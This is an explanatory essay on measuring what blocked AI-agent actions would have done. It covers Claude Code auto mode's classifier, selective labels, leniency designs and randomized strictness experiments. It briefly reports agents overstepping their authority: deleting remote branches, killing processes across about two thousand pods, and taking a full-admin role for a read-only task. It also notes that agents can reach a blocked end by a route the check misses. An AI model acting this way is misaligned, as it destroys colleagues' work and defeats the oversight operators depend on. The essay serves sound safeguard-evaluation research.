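# Randomizing safeguard strictness across AI agent deployments to measure what blocked actions would have done

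## Why the harm of a blocked action is unknown, and what randomizing strictness means

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files and calling outside services. Companies that deploy agents usually add a safeguard that checks actions before they run. Either a person has to approve the action, or a second model screens it and may block it. If an action runs, the operator can see what it did. If the safeguard blocks it, the consequences never occur, and nobody finds out whether the block prevented a serious loss or only caused a short delay. Randomizing safeguard strictness means randomly assigning agent work to a stricter or looser safeguard and comparing the harm that follows, which gives the operator some of this missing information.

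A user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code repository. Local branches are on the user's own machine, and remote ones are on a server that colleagues share. The agent lists the remote branches, builds a pattern to match the old ones and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) adapts this case from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, as an example of what the automatic check in its coding agent, Claude Code, should block. The request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have had only local branches in mind.

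Suppose the check does block the command. The branches on the list may all have held work that the team had merged months before, in which case nobody would have noticed their deletion. Or one might have held a week of a colleague's unmerged work, and the harm would have depended largely on whether the colleague had another copy on a laptop. The session log records the command, the time and the verdict, and more logging would not help much. An investigator could narrow the possibilities by checking afterwards whether the branches contained unmerged work, but could not observe who would have missed it, how soon, or how much harm the loss would have done, because the deletion never happened.

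### Two outcomes, one of them missing

A *gated action* is an agent action that must pass a human approver or an automated check before it runs, and the *approver* is the person or model that allows or blocks it. Let D = 1 if the approver blocks the action and D = 0 if the approver allows it. Each gated action then has two potential outcomes: Y(0), the harm that follows if the approver allows it, and Y(1), the harm that follows if the approver blocks it. Harm can be a plain yes or no, or a cost in hours or money. The operator observes only

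Y = (1 − D) · Y(0) + D · Y(1),

so an allowed action reveals Y(0) and a blocked one reveals Y(1). The block prevented Y(0) − Y(1), and no single action ever shows both terms. *Blocked-action harm*, the harm that blocked actions would have caused had they run, is the sum of Y(0) over the actions with D = 1, which are exactly the actions for which Y(0) is missing.

For agents, Y(1) is not necessarily zero, even though the blocked action never ran, because the session continues after the block. When Claude Code's check blocks an action, the agent receives the denial with an instruction to find a safer path. The agent may then delete only the local branches, ask the user, or reach the same end by a route that the check does not catch. The user can also intervene. *Choose a permission mode*, a page in Anthropic's product documentation, describes a list of recently denied actions from which the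 user can retry any entry with manual approval. Those retries supply outcomes for some blocked actions, but the sample is badly skewed, since users presumably override the blocks that they believe to be mistakes.

Statisticians call the general difficulty the *selective labels problem*, in which the data contain outcomes only for the cases that an earlier decision-maker let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term and illustrated it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have come back for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) connect the problem to older econometric work from 1979 and 1989. They warn that accuracy computed only from observed outcomes can overstate performance,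 for instance if the people whom judges kept in jail would not have reoffended.

Lending records also lack outcomes for refused applications, so they can be used to test a stricter rule but not a looser one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate small-loan decisions previously made by human loan officers. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, D'Amour could check its prediction against the repayment record. There was no such record for loans the model would have approved but an officer had refused. Similarly, an operator of AI agents can run a stricter safeguard over last month's allowed actions and see which harmful ones it would have stopped. The operator can't test a looser safeguard this way, because the actions it would newly allow were blocked and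 their outcomes were never observed.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve this problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe it as a gap between two probabilities. In the notation used here, a model trained on the record estimates P(Y(0) = 1 | X, D = 0), the chance of harm among actions with recorded features X that the approver allowed. The operator wants P(Y(0) = 1 | X), the chance of harm among all actions with those features. The two are equal only if the approver's choice carries no information about harm beyond X, and a good approver will use any information available, including things nobody records. For some cases there are no data at all. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so bail records there contain little or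 no data on how such defendants behave when free. Similarly, if a rule always blocks force pushes (commands that overwrite the shared history of a repository), the agent's record contains no data on what happens when they are allowed.

### How Claude Code gates actions

Until recently, users normally approved Claude Code's actions themselves. The program asked before it ran a command or changed a file, and users accepted 93% of the prompts, a rate so high that they probably did not read each one. Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, has a model make most of these decisions. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several paid plans would start in auto mode, and Anthropic has since made it the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions more widely.

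Most actions in auto mode run without a check by the classifier model. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text search, run immediately, as do commands that match narrow rules set by the user. File edits inside the project directory also run unchecked, because version control lets the user review them later. The classifier checks all other actions, which include shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools, and file operations outside the project. Only these actions are gated actions as defined above.

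The classifier works in two stages. A fast first pass answers yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons step by step about the same input and can clear the action. The input consists mainly of the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations and the output of its tools so that plausible excuses from the agent and hostile text on web pages can't influence the decision.

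A *safeguard configuration* is the set of rules, thresholds and escalation settings that decide which gated actions the safeguard blocks. In auto mode, much of the configuration is written in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes hard denials, which neither exceptions nor the user's instructions can override, and soft denials, which a listed exception or a specific instruction can override. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force push, but "clean up the repo" does not. Administrators can also list the repositories, storage buckets and domains that their organization trusts. Adding an exception loosens the configuration, and adding a denial tightens it. Users cannot change the escalation setting, which pauses auto mode and returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

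*Strictness* is the share of comparable gated actions that an approver or configuration blocks, and its opposite is leniency. The actions must be comparable because the share blocked also depends on the kind of work a team does. Under the same rules, a team that runs database migrations all day will have more actions blocked than a team that edits documentation, even though its configuration is no stricter.

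### What the published error rates leave open

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: ordinary tool calls by its employees, real "overeager" actions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized, and synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Benign actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real overeager actions) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic leaks) |
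|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The deployed pipeline therefore blocks very few harmless actions and misses about nine of the 52 overeager ones, a 17% miss rate that Anthropic openly reports. These are respectable figures for a classifier, but they measure how well it sorts actions, not how much harm the blocked actions would have done.

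The 52 cases in the test set don't show what blocking prevents. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, and a refused action never ran. The label "dangerous" is a judgement about a command, and for the refused commands there is no outcome to check it against. This is the selective labels problem, and collecting 5,200 cases in the same way would not solve it. The set's small size is a lesser problem. Each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person to capture and label it, so there are few. With nine misses in 52, a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%, and Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage.

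The cases also don't show what fraction of all tool calls are dangerous, and the share of blocks that are warranted depends on that fraction. Suppose one call in 10,000 is dangerous. At the published error rates, the classifier then makes about 40 needless blocks and 0.8 warranted ones per 10,000 calls, so about 98% of its blocks are needless. If one call in 100 is dangerous, the same error rates give about 40 needless blocks and 83 warranted ones, so about two thirds are warranted. Even a warranted block may have prevented little harm if the action was easy to reverse or the agent did something equivalent soon afterwards.

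In its August announcement, Anthropic describes three actions inside the company as incidents that auto mode "prevented". In one, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs in progress. It is hard to imagine that being harmless. In another, a task called for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. This was a bad choice and the block was right, but the agent might have just read the bills and stopped. The announcement also cites the fact that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a denial as evidence of "real work", but a classifier that blocked at random would produce denials too.

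The same announcement also contains figures that are closer to a comparison of outcomes, since they measure what agents did rather than how a classifier would have labeled it. Among sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But nobody assigned the sessions to modes at random. Anthropic advises users to review actions by hand when they change production infrastructure, and users who follow that advice move the riskiest work into the manual group. The figures don't show how much of the gap would remain after accounting for this.

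Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a system's predictive accuracy does not show that people fare better when it is used, so evaluators should treat the system as an intervention and measure its effects on outcomes. Their examples come from courts, hospitals and welfare offices. For a safeguard, the intervention is its strictness, so evaluators should measure how changing the strictness affects outcomes.

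### Assigning strictness by lottery

Under the proposal, the operator randomly assigns units of agent work to a stricter or a looser safeguard. A unit may be a single action, a session or a whole deployment, and each group of units is called an *arm*. Because the assignment is random, the arms contain the same mix of tasks, users and hazards, apart from chance differences. Some requests to clean up old branches land in the stricter arm, where the safeguard blocks the remote deletion, and others land in the looser arm, where the deletion runs. The operator then counts harms such as lost work, leaked credentials or outages in each arm over the following days or weeks. A *marginal action* is one that the stricter arm blocks and the looser arm allows. If the arms differ only in whether marginal actions run, the operator can attribute the difference in harm to those actions.

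The operator does not need to know which actions those were. With two automated configurations, the operator can often find out by running the stricter rules on actions that the looser arm allowed. With human approvers this is impossible because, as D'Amour points out, nobody can observe how the same person would have decided the same case under the other condition. Comparing totals works either way, but it requires an assumption that D'Amour states explicitly, that the outcome of a case depends on the decision it received and not on how that decision was made or what happened to other cases. A developer who learns that she is in the looser arm and starts checking everything twice would violate this assumption.

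*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) proposes using random assignment to address selective labels where humans must keep the final say. It randomizes whether a human decision-maker receives an AI recommendation, while the human still decides every case. Operators of AI agents can similarly randomize the rules an approver works under, leaving each decision to the approver. Approvers also differ in leniency by accident, but anyone relying on those differences has to argue that they are as good as random.

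The experiment cannot measure the harm of actions that both arms block. If neither configuration ever allows a force push, for example, running the experiment longer won't show what force pushes would have done. This limit is tolerable for many purposes, because an operator deciding where to set a threshold needs to know about the actions that one setting blocks and the next allows.

Auto mode's own two stages give an idea of the stakes. Imagine a stricter arm that uses the first stage alone and a looser arm that uses both. On the published rates, the stricter arm stops about 10.4 more of every 100 dangerous actions and needlessly stops 8.1 more of every 100 benign ones. Let π be the share of actions that are dangerous, h the average harm that stopping one of them prevents, and c the cost of a needless stop. The stricter setting is worth having if

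0.104 · π · h > 0.081 · (1 − π) · c.

If one action in a thousand is dangerous, h has to be about 780 times c for the condition to hold. A needless stop usually leads to one retry, so the condition could easily hold or fail. We cannot tell which from the error rates, because they include neither π nor h. If the benign actions do no harm, the difference in harm per action between the arms estimates the whole left-hand side, so the experiment does not need to estimate π and h separately.

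An operator can use the same comparison to judge whether an added safeguard is worthwhile, such as a human sign-off on top of a classifier, by requiring the sign-off in only one arm. The extra waiting time and wages are easy to measure. The safeguard often delays one person to protect another. For example, a developer might wait for a sign-off that prevents a colleague's branch from being lost.

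## What accidental differences in leniency can show, and what assignment by lottery adds

When a company has several human approvers, some are stricter than others, even if nobody planned an experiment. One approver might allow nearly everything while a colleague blocks one command in ten. If chance decides which of the two receives an action, the company can compare the harm that follows in the two caseloads, much as if it had assigned the actions by lottery. Economists call this a *leniency design* and have used it to study courts, patent offices and hospitals for about two decades. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, count at least 136 such studies. They also cite a 1932 study of New Jersey trial judges that shows how large accidental differences can be. Among convicted defendants assigned to judges at random, the most severe judge imprisoned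 57.7% and the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Leniency Designs*, explain the method with patents. Startups that win a patent later file more applications than startups that don't, but stronger companies are more likely to win and would have filed more anyway, so comparing the two groups tends to overstate the patent's effect. Suppose instead that a coin flip sends each application to one of two examiners, one of whom grants more patents. Chance differences aside, both examiners get the same mix of companies. If the companies that got the more lenient examiner later file more applications on average, the extra patents explain the difference, and dividing that difference by the gap in grant rates gives the effect per patent.

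The same reasoning works with approvers in place of examiners and blocks in place of patents. If a coin flip sent each agent action to one of two approvers, the leniency design would be a two-arm lottery. In practice, companies rarely assign approvers at random, and two approvers differ in more than how often they block. So a leniency design needs three assumptions. Assignment to approvers must be as good as random. Approvers must affect harm only by allowing or blocking actions, which economists call the *exclusion restriction*. And approvers must rank actions in the same order and differ only in the threshold at which they block, a condition called *monotonicity*.

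### How actions reach approvers

Chyn and colleagues note that assignment is not random if certain judges take cases at certain hours or specialize in certain kinds of case. Companies have good reasons to organize approvals in both ways. The night shift gets overnight batch jobs and emergency repairs, the database team gets migrations, and a severity rule sends the most alarming commands to the most experienced person. Some approvers therefore get riskier work, and they may be stricter because of it. Suppose a senior approver handles production changes, blocks 10% of them and sees four harmful incidents per 1,000 actions, while a junior approver handles documentation, blocks 2% and sees one incident per 1,000. Someone who compared only these figures might conclude that blocking causes harm.

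To make the comparison fair, researchers can compare approvers only within groups where actions are assigned arbitrarily. The US patent office sends each application to an "art unit", a group of examiners who specialize in one technology. The unit then often assigns applications by the last digit of the serial number or gives them to whoever is free. Researchers therefore compare examiners within the same unit and year. For agent approvals, the equivalent group is the approvers who share a queue during one shift, where the next free approver reviews the next action.

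The company can then check whether strict and lenient approvers in that queue received similar work, using features fixed before assignment, such as whether the command touched production. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues ran this check on eight features of patent applications and found one difference significant at the 5% level and none at the 1% level. A balance check cannot rule out differences in features that nobody recorded.

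If a junior approver passes a difficult command to a senior one, the log may record only the senior approver, who received the command because it was difficult. The company should attribute each action to the approver who received it first, even if someone else made the final decision.

A leniency design doesn't work when developers approve their own agent's actions, as Claude Code users do in manual mode. Each developer reviews only their own agent's actions, so there is no way to tell whether someone blocks more because they are stricter or because their agent's work is more dangerous. The method suits a central review desk, where reviewers share a caseload.

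### What else approvers do

Judges who decide on pre-trial detention may also decide whether a defendant gets a court-appointed lawyer. If the lawyer affects the outcome, comparing judges mixes the effects of the two decisions. Approvers of agent actions have more ways than judges to affect the outcome. Before allowing an action, they can ask for a backup, narrow a pattern that matches too many files, or message the colleague whose branch the agent is about to delete. Strict approvers are probably more careful and do these things more often. If one of them allows a deletion after asking the agent to save a copy, the log shows an allowed action that did no harm, and a comparison based on leniency would attribute the good result to that approver's blocks.

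Some of these side effects can be measured. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues worry that lenient patent examiners may also be faster, and they suggest running the same calculation with review time as the outcome. A company could do this with approval time, the number of edited commands and the number of backups requested. If strict approvers also request more backups, the company can't attribute the whole difference in harm to blocking.

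*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of all the assumptions together. Applied to approvals, the idea is that a stricter approver allows only a subset of what a more lenient one allows. Out of every 1,000 actions received, a stricter approver should therefore allow no more actions that cause harm, and no more that cause no harm, than a lenient one does, except by chance. On court data from an earlier study, the test rejected the assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. Coulibaly and colleagues take random assignment as given, so they attribute such failures to the exclusion restriction or to monotonicity, but the test cannot separate the two. The test also has little power for a company with only a handful of harmful incidents a year, so passing it would be weak evidence that the assumptions hold.

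### When approvers disagree about what is dangerous

Monotonicity is a strong requirement. If one approver would block an action that another would allow, the first must never allow anything that the second would block. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) gives the example of a judge who is tough on drug offenses but lenient toward white-collar crime. Similarly, one approver could easily be stricter than another about network access but more lenient about file deletion.

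Such disagreements can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose that, out of 1,000 actions, the stricter of two approvers blocks 50 network calls that the other allows, and the more lenient one blocks 20 deletions that the stricter one allows. If one in 50 of these network calls and one in ten of these deletions would do harm, the stricter approver allows two harmful deletions and the more lenient one allows one harmful network call. The stricter approver blocks 30 more actions and ends up with more harm, although every block either prevented harm or had no effect on it.

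Differences in skill cause the same problem. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found in 2022 that skill accounts for about 40% of the variation in radiologists' leniency. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt a common ranking. A less skilled radiologist misses some real cases and flags some healthy patients, which differs from applying a higher or lower threshold. An approver who reads shell scripts poorly will also make both kinds of error.

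Ordinary leniency data rarely show how often rankings conflict, because only one person decides each case. Sigstad's *Monotonicity among Judges* avoids this problem by using courts where several judges vote on the same case.

| | São Paulo Appeal Court | Brazilian Superior Court | US Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which some pair of judges breaks the common ranking | 35% | 49% | 42% |
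| Cases that break the ranking on average across judges | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Cases in which the strictest and most lenient judges swap places | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Sum of negative weights in the standard estimate | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Violations are frequent, but most cause little error because a comparison of many judges only needs the ranking to hold on average. For each case, the judges who vote for the tougher outcome must be stricter on average than those who vote against it. Sigstad also shows that reversals are rare when only the strictest and most lenient judges are compared. If the decision had an effect of 0.3 in ordinary cases and 0.6 in the cases that break the ranking, this comparison would be off by 0.02 in São Paulo and 0.004 at the US Supreme Court.

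This is good news for research on courts, but I would not apply it to agents without correcting for how unevenly harm is spread.

The standard estimate is a weighted average of the decision's effect in each case, and cases that break the ranking on average get negative weights. In São Paulo the negative weights add up to 0.09 and the positive ones to 1.09. If the decision's effect is twice as large in the ranking-breaking cases as in the rest, the estimate is about 9% too low. If it is more than 12 times as large, the estimate has the wrong sign. Losing a production database can easily do a thousand times as much damage as losing a scratch file, so even small negative weights could matter for agents.

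Mungan (2026), in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, doubts even the weaker, average condition. Mungan argues on theoretical grounds that it fails for judges who update their beliefs rationally on symmetric evidence and start without strong presumptions. Agent approvers probably don't fit that description, since nearly all of them start with a strong presumption that the command is fine. But Mungan also points out that violations are hard to detect, and Sigstad's courts support this. São Paulo and the US Supreme Court both pass a common check, which tests whether judges who are strict on one kind of case are also strict on others.

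For agents, one dataset has two approvers judging the same commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, and auto mode's classifier blocked 937. The testers and the classifier disagreed on 806 commands, and the classifier was stricter on 800 of them.

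Every command in that comparison was dangerous, so the almost perfect common ranking may not hold for harmless ones. Users refuse about 3% of everyday permission prompts, while the classifier's published false-alarm rate on benign tool calls is 0.4%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of actions, but people may well be stricter than the classifier about harmless commands and much laxer about dangerous ones. In that case, neither is simply a looser version of the other.

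### Many approvers with few actions each

Even if all three assumptions hold, a company with 40 approvers has to estimate 40 block rates, some from very few actions. If an approver handled 20 actions, a single block raises the measured rate by five percentage points. Approvers mostly block actions that look dangerous, so an approver's measured strictness partly reflects how dangerous the actions they were assigned happened to be, which is the influence random assignment was supposed to remove.

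The standard estimator, two-stage least squares, predicts each decision from who made it and then relates outcomes to the prediction. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb for its bias when there are many decision-makers:

bias of two-stage least squares ≈ bias of the naive comparison / ((1 − R²) · E[F]).

Here R² is the share of variation in decisions explained by who made them, and it is usually close to zero. E[F] is the expected value of a statistic that measures how clearly the data separate the decision-makers' rates. About a tenth of the naive bias remains when E[F] is 10, and almost all of it remains when E[F] is near 1.

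The unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator, or UJIVE, measures the strictness of the approver who handled an action using all the data except that action, so the action's own outcome can't affect the measure. It compares the approver with the others who could have received the action. If the company assigns whole sessions to approvers, it has to leave out the whole session, because actions within a session resemble each other.

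Their reanalysis of 32,514 first-time patent applications by startups shows the difference. In the naive comparison, a granted patent raises the chance that the company applies again by 23.4 percentage points. Two-stage least squares gives nearly the same estimate, 23.2 points, and appears precise, with a standard error of 1.6. UJIVE gives 17.3 points with a standard error of 5.5. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5 to 28 points and contains the naive estimate, so these data alone don't prove the naive estimate wrong. They do show that, even with more than 30,000 cases, differences between examiners give only an imprecise estimate once the calculation properly accounts for noise.

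### Manual approval against auto mode

Users chose their own safeguard in the comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions, so it does not use a leniency design. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode. The sessions came from accounts that had opted in to data use, and Anthropic had a model grade each one on two scales from 0 to 10. The first scale measured the severity of harm, where 0 meant a fully reversible action in the local workspace and 7, the threshold used for the two percentages, meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The gap between manual approval and auto mode held at every severity level.

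The users' choice of mode could produce such a gap on its own. Suppose that risky sessions end in serious harm 10% of the time and ordinary ones 1% of the time, whatever the mode. We would then get the published figures if 59% of the flagged manual sessions and 16% of the flagged auto mode sessions were risky. That is a big difference in the mix of work, but it isn't absurd, since the company tells users to review production changes by hand.

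The flagging is at least as serious a problem, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, and catches all the harmful ones, the percentages are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. The pipeline might flag more auto mode sessions simply because they are longer and contain more actions. But longer sessions also give an agent more chances to do harm, so a comparison per action could favor auto mode more than the published one does.

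The harm scores are uncertain because a model infers them from transcripts, and nobody reports having checked them against what the affected teams actually lost. The model also has to classify whether a user who clicked "approve" had asked for the action. If it doesn't count a click as a request, harms that users knowingly accepted count against manual approval. Restricting the sample to opted-in accounts mostly limits how far the result generalizes, but it could also widen or narrow the gap if opting in is associated with different habits in the two groups.

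Some of the gap is probably real. In the tester study, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89% of the same ones. At least some of that difference probably carries over to real work.

Anthropic could have measured the real part when it made auto mode the default in August. It could have randomly chosen half of the accounts that had no preset mode, given them the new default a month before the rest, and compared harm across all sessions in the two halves, including sessions of users who switched back. As of early October 2026, no operator appears to have published a randomized comparison of safeguard strictness in live agent deployments.

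### What the lottery fixes

In a lottery the operator sets and records the chance of landing in each arm. It no longer has to argue that shifts and queues are close enough to random, and it needs to adjust only for groups to which it gave different chances. The operator also chooses the *first stage*, the difference in block rate between the arms. If two approvers' block rates differ by two percentage points, whether an action is blocked depends on who receives it for only about 20 of every 1,000 actions. Setting the arms ten points apart raises that number to 100, but this lets more doubtful actions run in the looser arm. The bias that UJIVE corrects does not arise, because there are two arms with large caseloads instead of 40 approvers with small ones.

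With automated rules, the operator can also ensure a common ranking by making the looser configuration a copy of the stricter one with some denials removed. The looser one then can't block anything that the stricter one allows. This is less certain when a model interprets rules written in prose, as in Claude Code's auto mode, because a new exception may shift the model's judgment on unrelated commands. The operator can check by running both configurations over the same logged actions and counting those that only the looser one blocks. Giving human approvers different instructions doesn't guarantee a common ranking.

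Assigning strictness by lottery does not stop it from affecting harm in ways other than blocking actions. In auto mode, three blocks in a row send the session back to manual approval, so a stricter arm also contains more human decisions, which may be inattentive. Developers who are tired of denials may switch modes or run the command themselves. The difference in harm between the arms is still a valid estimate of the effect of choosing the stricter setting, which is what many operators want to know, but it no longer isolates what the blocked actions would have done.

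Randomization also doesn't fix poor measurement of harm. If the operator misses half of all incidents in both arms, the measured difference is half the true one. If it finds incidents mainly by investigating blocks, it will investigate more in the stricter arm and may conclude that strictness causes harm. Grading only flagged sessions would bring back the denominator problem, because strictness can change which sessions the pipeline flags.

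### What accidental variation is still good for

Studying accidental differences in leniency exposes nobody to added risk, because the approvers have already decided and the actions have already run. The company can analyze two years of logs in a week, and those logs may include rare disasters that no experiment of reasonable length would catch. The differences between approvers may also be larger than any a cautious operator would introduce on purpose, as they were among the New Jersey judges.

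The logs can also be used to bound the harm that blocked actions would have done. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) takes this approach to the selective labels problem. Recovering the exact chance of harm among all cases requires an assumption that Chen, Li and Mao call overly strong. For approvals, it would mean that among actions with the same recorded features, the difference between strict and lenient approvers' approval rates is unrelated to how dangerous an action is. That is hard to believe, since approvers presumably agree about plainly catastrophic commands and differ over doubtful ones.

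Without the assumption, they derive a range for the harm rate with no blocking. Suppose the most lenient approver in a shared queue blocks 4% of actions, and another 0.3% of actions run and cause harm. If none of the blocked actions would have caused harm, the harm rate with no blocking would be 0.3%. If all of them would have, it would be 4.3%. The range is wide, but it requires no new data, and a more lenient approver would narrow it.

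A company that already has a shared queue can improve on accidental assignment with very little effort by picking at random among the available approvers and logging each draw. No approver becomes more lenient, and the company no longer has to defend the claim that assignment was random. The lottery doesn't solve the problems caused by the approvers' other habits, their conflicting rankings of actions, or the small number of actions each of them handles.

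## What to randomize: approvers, thresholds, or single blocked actions

An operator could randomize which person reviews an action, which safeguard configuration governs a session or an account, whether a single blocked action runs anyway, or whether an approver who has just blocked an action gets a message asking them to reconsider. These options let different actions through, so they measure different parts of the harm that blocked actions would have caused.

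### Random routing to human approvers

The simplest way to randomize a shared approval queue is to have software assign each action to an approver chosen at random from those on duty. The software has to do this before anyone sees the action, since approvers who can look first may leave the unpleasant ones for someone else. For each action, the company logs who was on duty, each person's chance of being chosen, whom the software chose, and who made the final decision. It also logs what else the person who decided did, such as editing the command or asking for a backup.

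The log should include each approver's chance of being assigned a request, because that chance varies over the day. An approver who shares the night shift with one colleague receives half of its emergency repairs, but might receive only a tenth of the daytime queue. This person gets riskier work than someone who works only days, even though every draw was random. Approvers therefore still need to be compared within the same shift. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues liken this to a randomized trial in which the chance of treatment differs between groups.

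Random routing only fixes how actions are assigned to approvers. The company still can't choose how much its approvers differ in strictness, and if they all allow 97% or 98% of what they see, the choice of approver will rarely change whether an action is allowed. Random routing also leaves the approvers' other habits and conflicting rankings in place.

### Random assignment to a stricter or looser configuration

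An operator with an automated check can avoid most of these problems by writing two safeguard configurations, which can differ as much as it chooses, and randomly assigning sessions, accounts or whole deployments to one of them. The operator needs to log the assigned configuration and its version, the probability of that assignment, and the score and verdict for every gated action. It also needs to log an identifier so that a lost branch or a leaked key can be traced to the session responsible, perhaps weeks later.

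In the simplest case, both arms use the same risk score with different thresholds. Suppose the stricter arm blocks every action that scores above 50, and the looser arm blocks every action that scores above 70. These thresholds are *nested*, meaning that the stricter arm would block every action the looser arm blocks. The marginal actions are those that score above 50 but not above 70. Because the thresholds are nested, the first stage equals the marginal actions' share of all gated actions.

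The two stages of Claude Code's classifier are nested even without a numerical score. The second stage receives only what the first has flagged, so an arm that runs both can't block anything the first stage alone would allow.

This guarantee requires both arms to use the same score for each action. A language model may rate a command 45 on one run and 75 on the next, so if each arm calls the model separately, the looser arm may block a command that the stricter arm would have allowed. The operator should compute the score once and apply both thresholds to it.

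Two human approvers don't apply different thresholds to a shared score, so the stricter one may not block everything the other blocks. Coulibaly and colleagues discuss a weaker assumption for judges, which requires only those with the same observed characteristics to rank cases alike. For approvals, this would mean comparing approvers only within the same specialty, such as databases or networks.

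Even a single approver may block a command in the morning and allow it in the afternoon. *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (2014) gives a condition for such cases, called stochastic monotonicity. It requires only that the stricter approver be at least as likely as the lenient one to block each kind of action. This is easier to believe than a fixed common ranking, but the company still has to argue for it, which it would not have to do with nested thresholds.

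### Releasing single blocked actions

To learn about actions that both configurations would block, the operator can let a few of them run. The operator sets a *release probability* for each action in advance, which is the chance that it is allowed to run instead of being blocked.

The payments company Stripe used this method for card fraud. In his 2018 conference talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained that Stripe scores every payment for fraud risk and can block those above a threshold, which is 50 in his examples. This creates a selective labels problem. Stripe can't tell what would happen if it raised the threshold to 70, and it has to train its next model on payments that the current one allowed. In his illustration, a model retrained this way after a year performs much worse. He attributes most of the decline to the missing payments rather than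 to fraudsters adapting, which is often blamed.

The simplest remedy was to release 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked, regardless of their scores. Manapat illustrated this with made-up numbers. Out of a million payments, 900,000 score below 50 and go through, and 10,000 of them are fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50 and would normally be blocked. Stripe releases 5,000 of these and finds that 4,000 are fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 high-scoring payments, so there are about 80,000 frauds among the high-scoring payments and about 90,000 overall. The model therefore catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 80% (4,000 of 5,000).

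Real fraud is much rarer. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that the company wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If the model caught 890 of the 1,000 frauds in a million payments, it would flag about 1,890 payments. A 5% release would then let through about 95 payments, about 45 of them fraudulent, instead of 5,000 payments, 4,000 of them fraudulent.

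Uniform release also gives a payment that scores 100 the same chance of release as one that scores 51. Manapat argued that this wastes the budget, since the model's verdict is nearly certain for the first and uncertain for the second. In his example, a risk team deliberately lets through $10,000 of fraud a month for evaluation, and most of that money should go to payments near the threshold. He described a release probability that falls as the score rises, down to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at a score of 100. For each payment, the system logs an identifier, the score, the release probability, the original verdict and the verdict it carried out.

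Released payments no longer all stand for the same number of others, so the analyst weights each one by one over its release probability. The same works for agents. Let pᵢ be the release probability of action i, and let Rᵢ = 1 if the action runs and 0 if it stays blocked. The estimate of the harm that all these actions would have done is

Σ Rᵢ · Yᵢ(0) / pᵢ.

An action with a release probability of 0.2 enters the sum one time in five and is multiplied by five when it does. On average it contributes Yᵢ(0), so the sum is correct on average. If the operator never releases some kind of action, pᵢ is zero for those actions and the estimate doesn't cover them.

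In a small example from the talk, the log contains four payments with known outcomes. Two scored below 50 and have a weight of 1 each. One of these, with a score of 45, was fraudulent. Another fraudulent payment scored 65 and had a release probability of 0.2, so it has a weight of 5. The fourth payment was legitimate, scored between 50 and 62, and has a weight of 4.

| Threshold for blocking | Total weight above the threshold | Fraudulent weight above the threshold | Precision | Recall |
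|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

Four payments are far too few for a reliable estimate. But an analyst can use one log to evaluate any number of thresholds, including ones Stripe never used, while an experiment with two configurations compares only those two.

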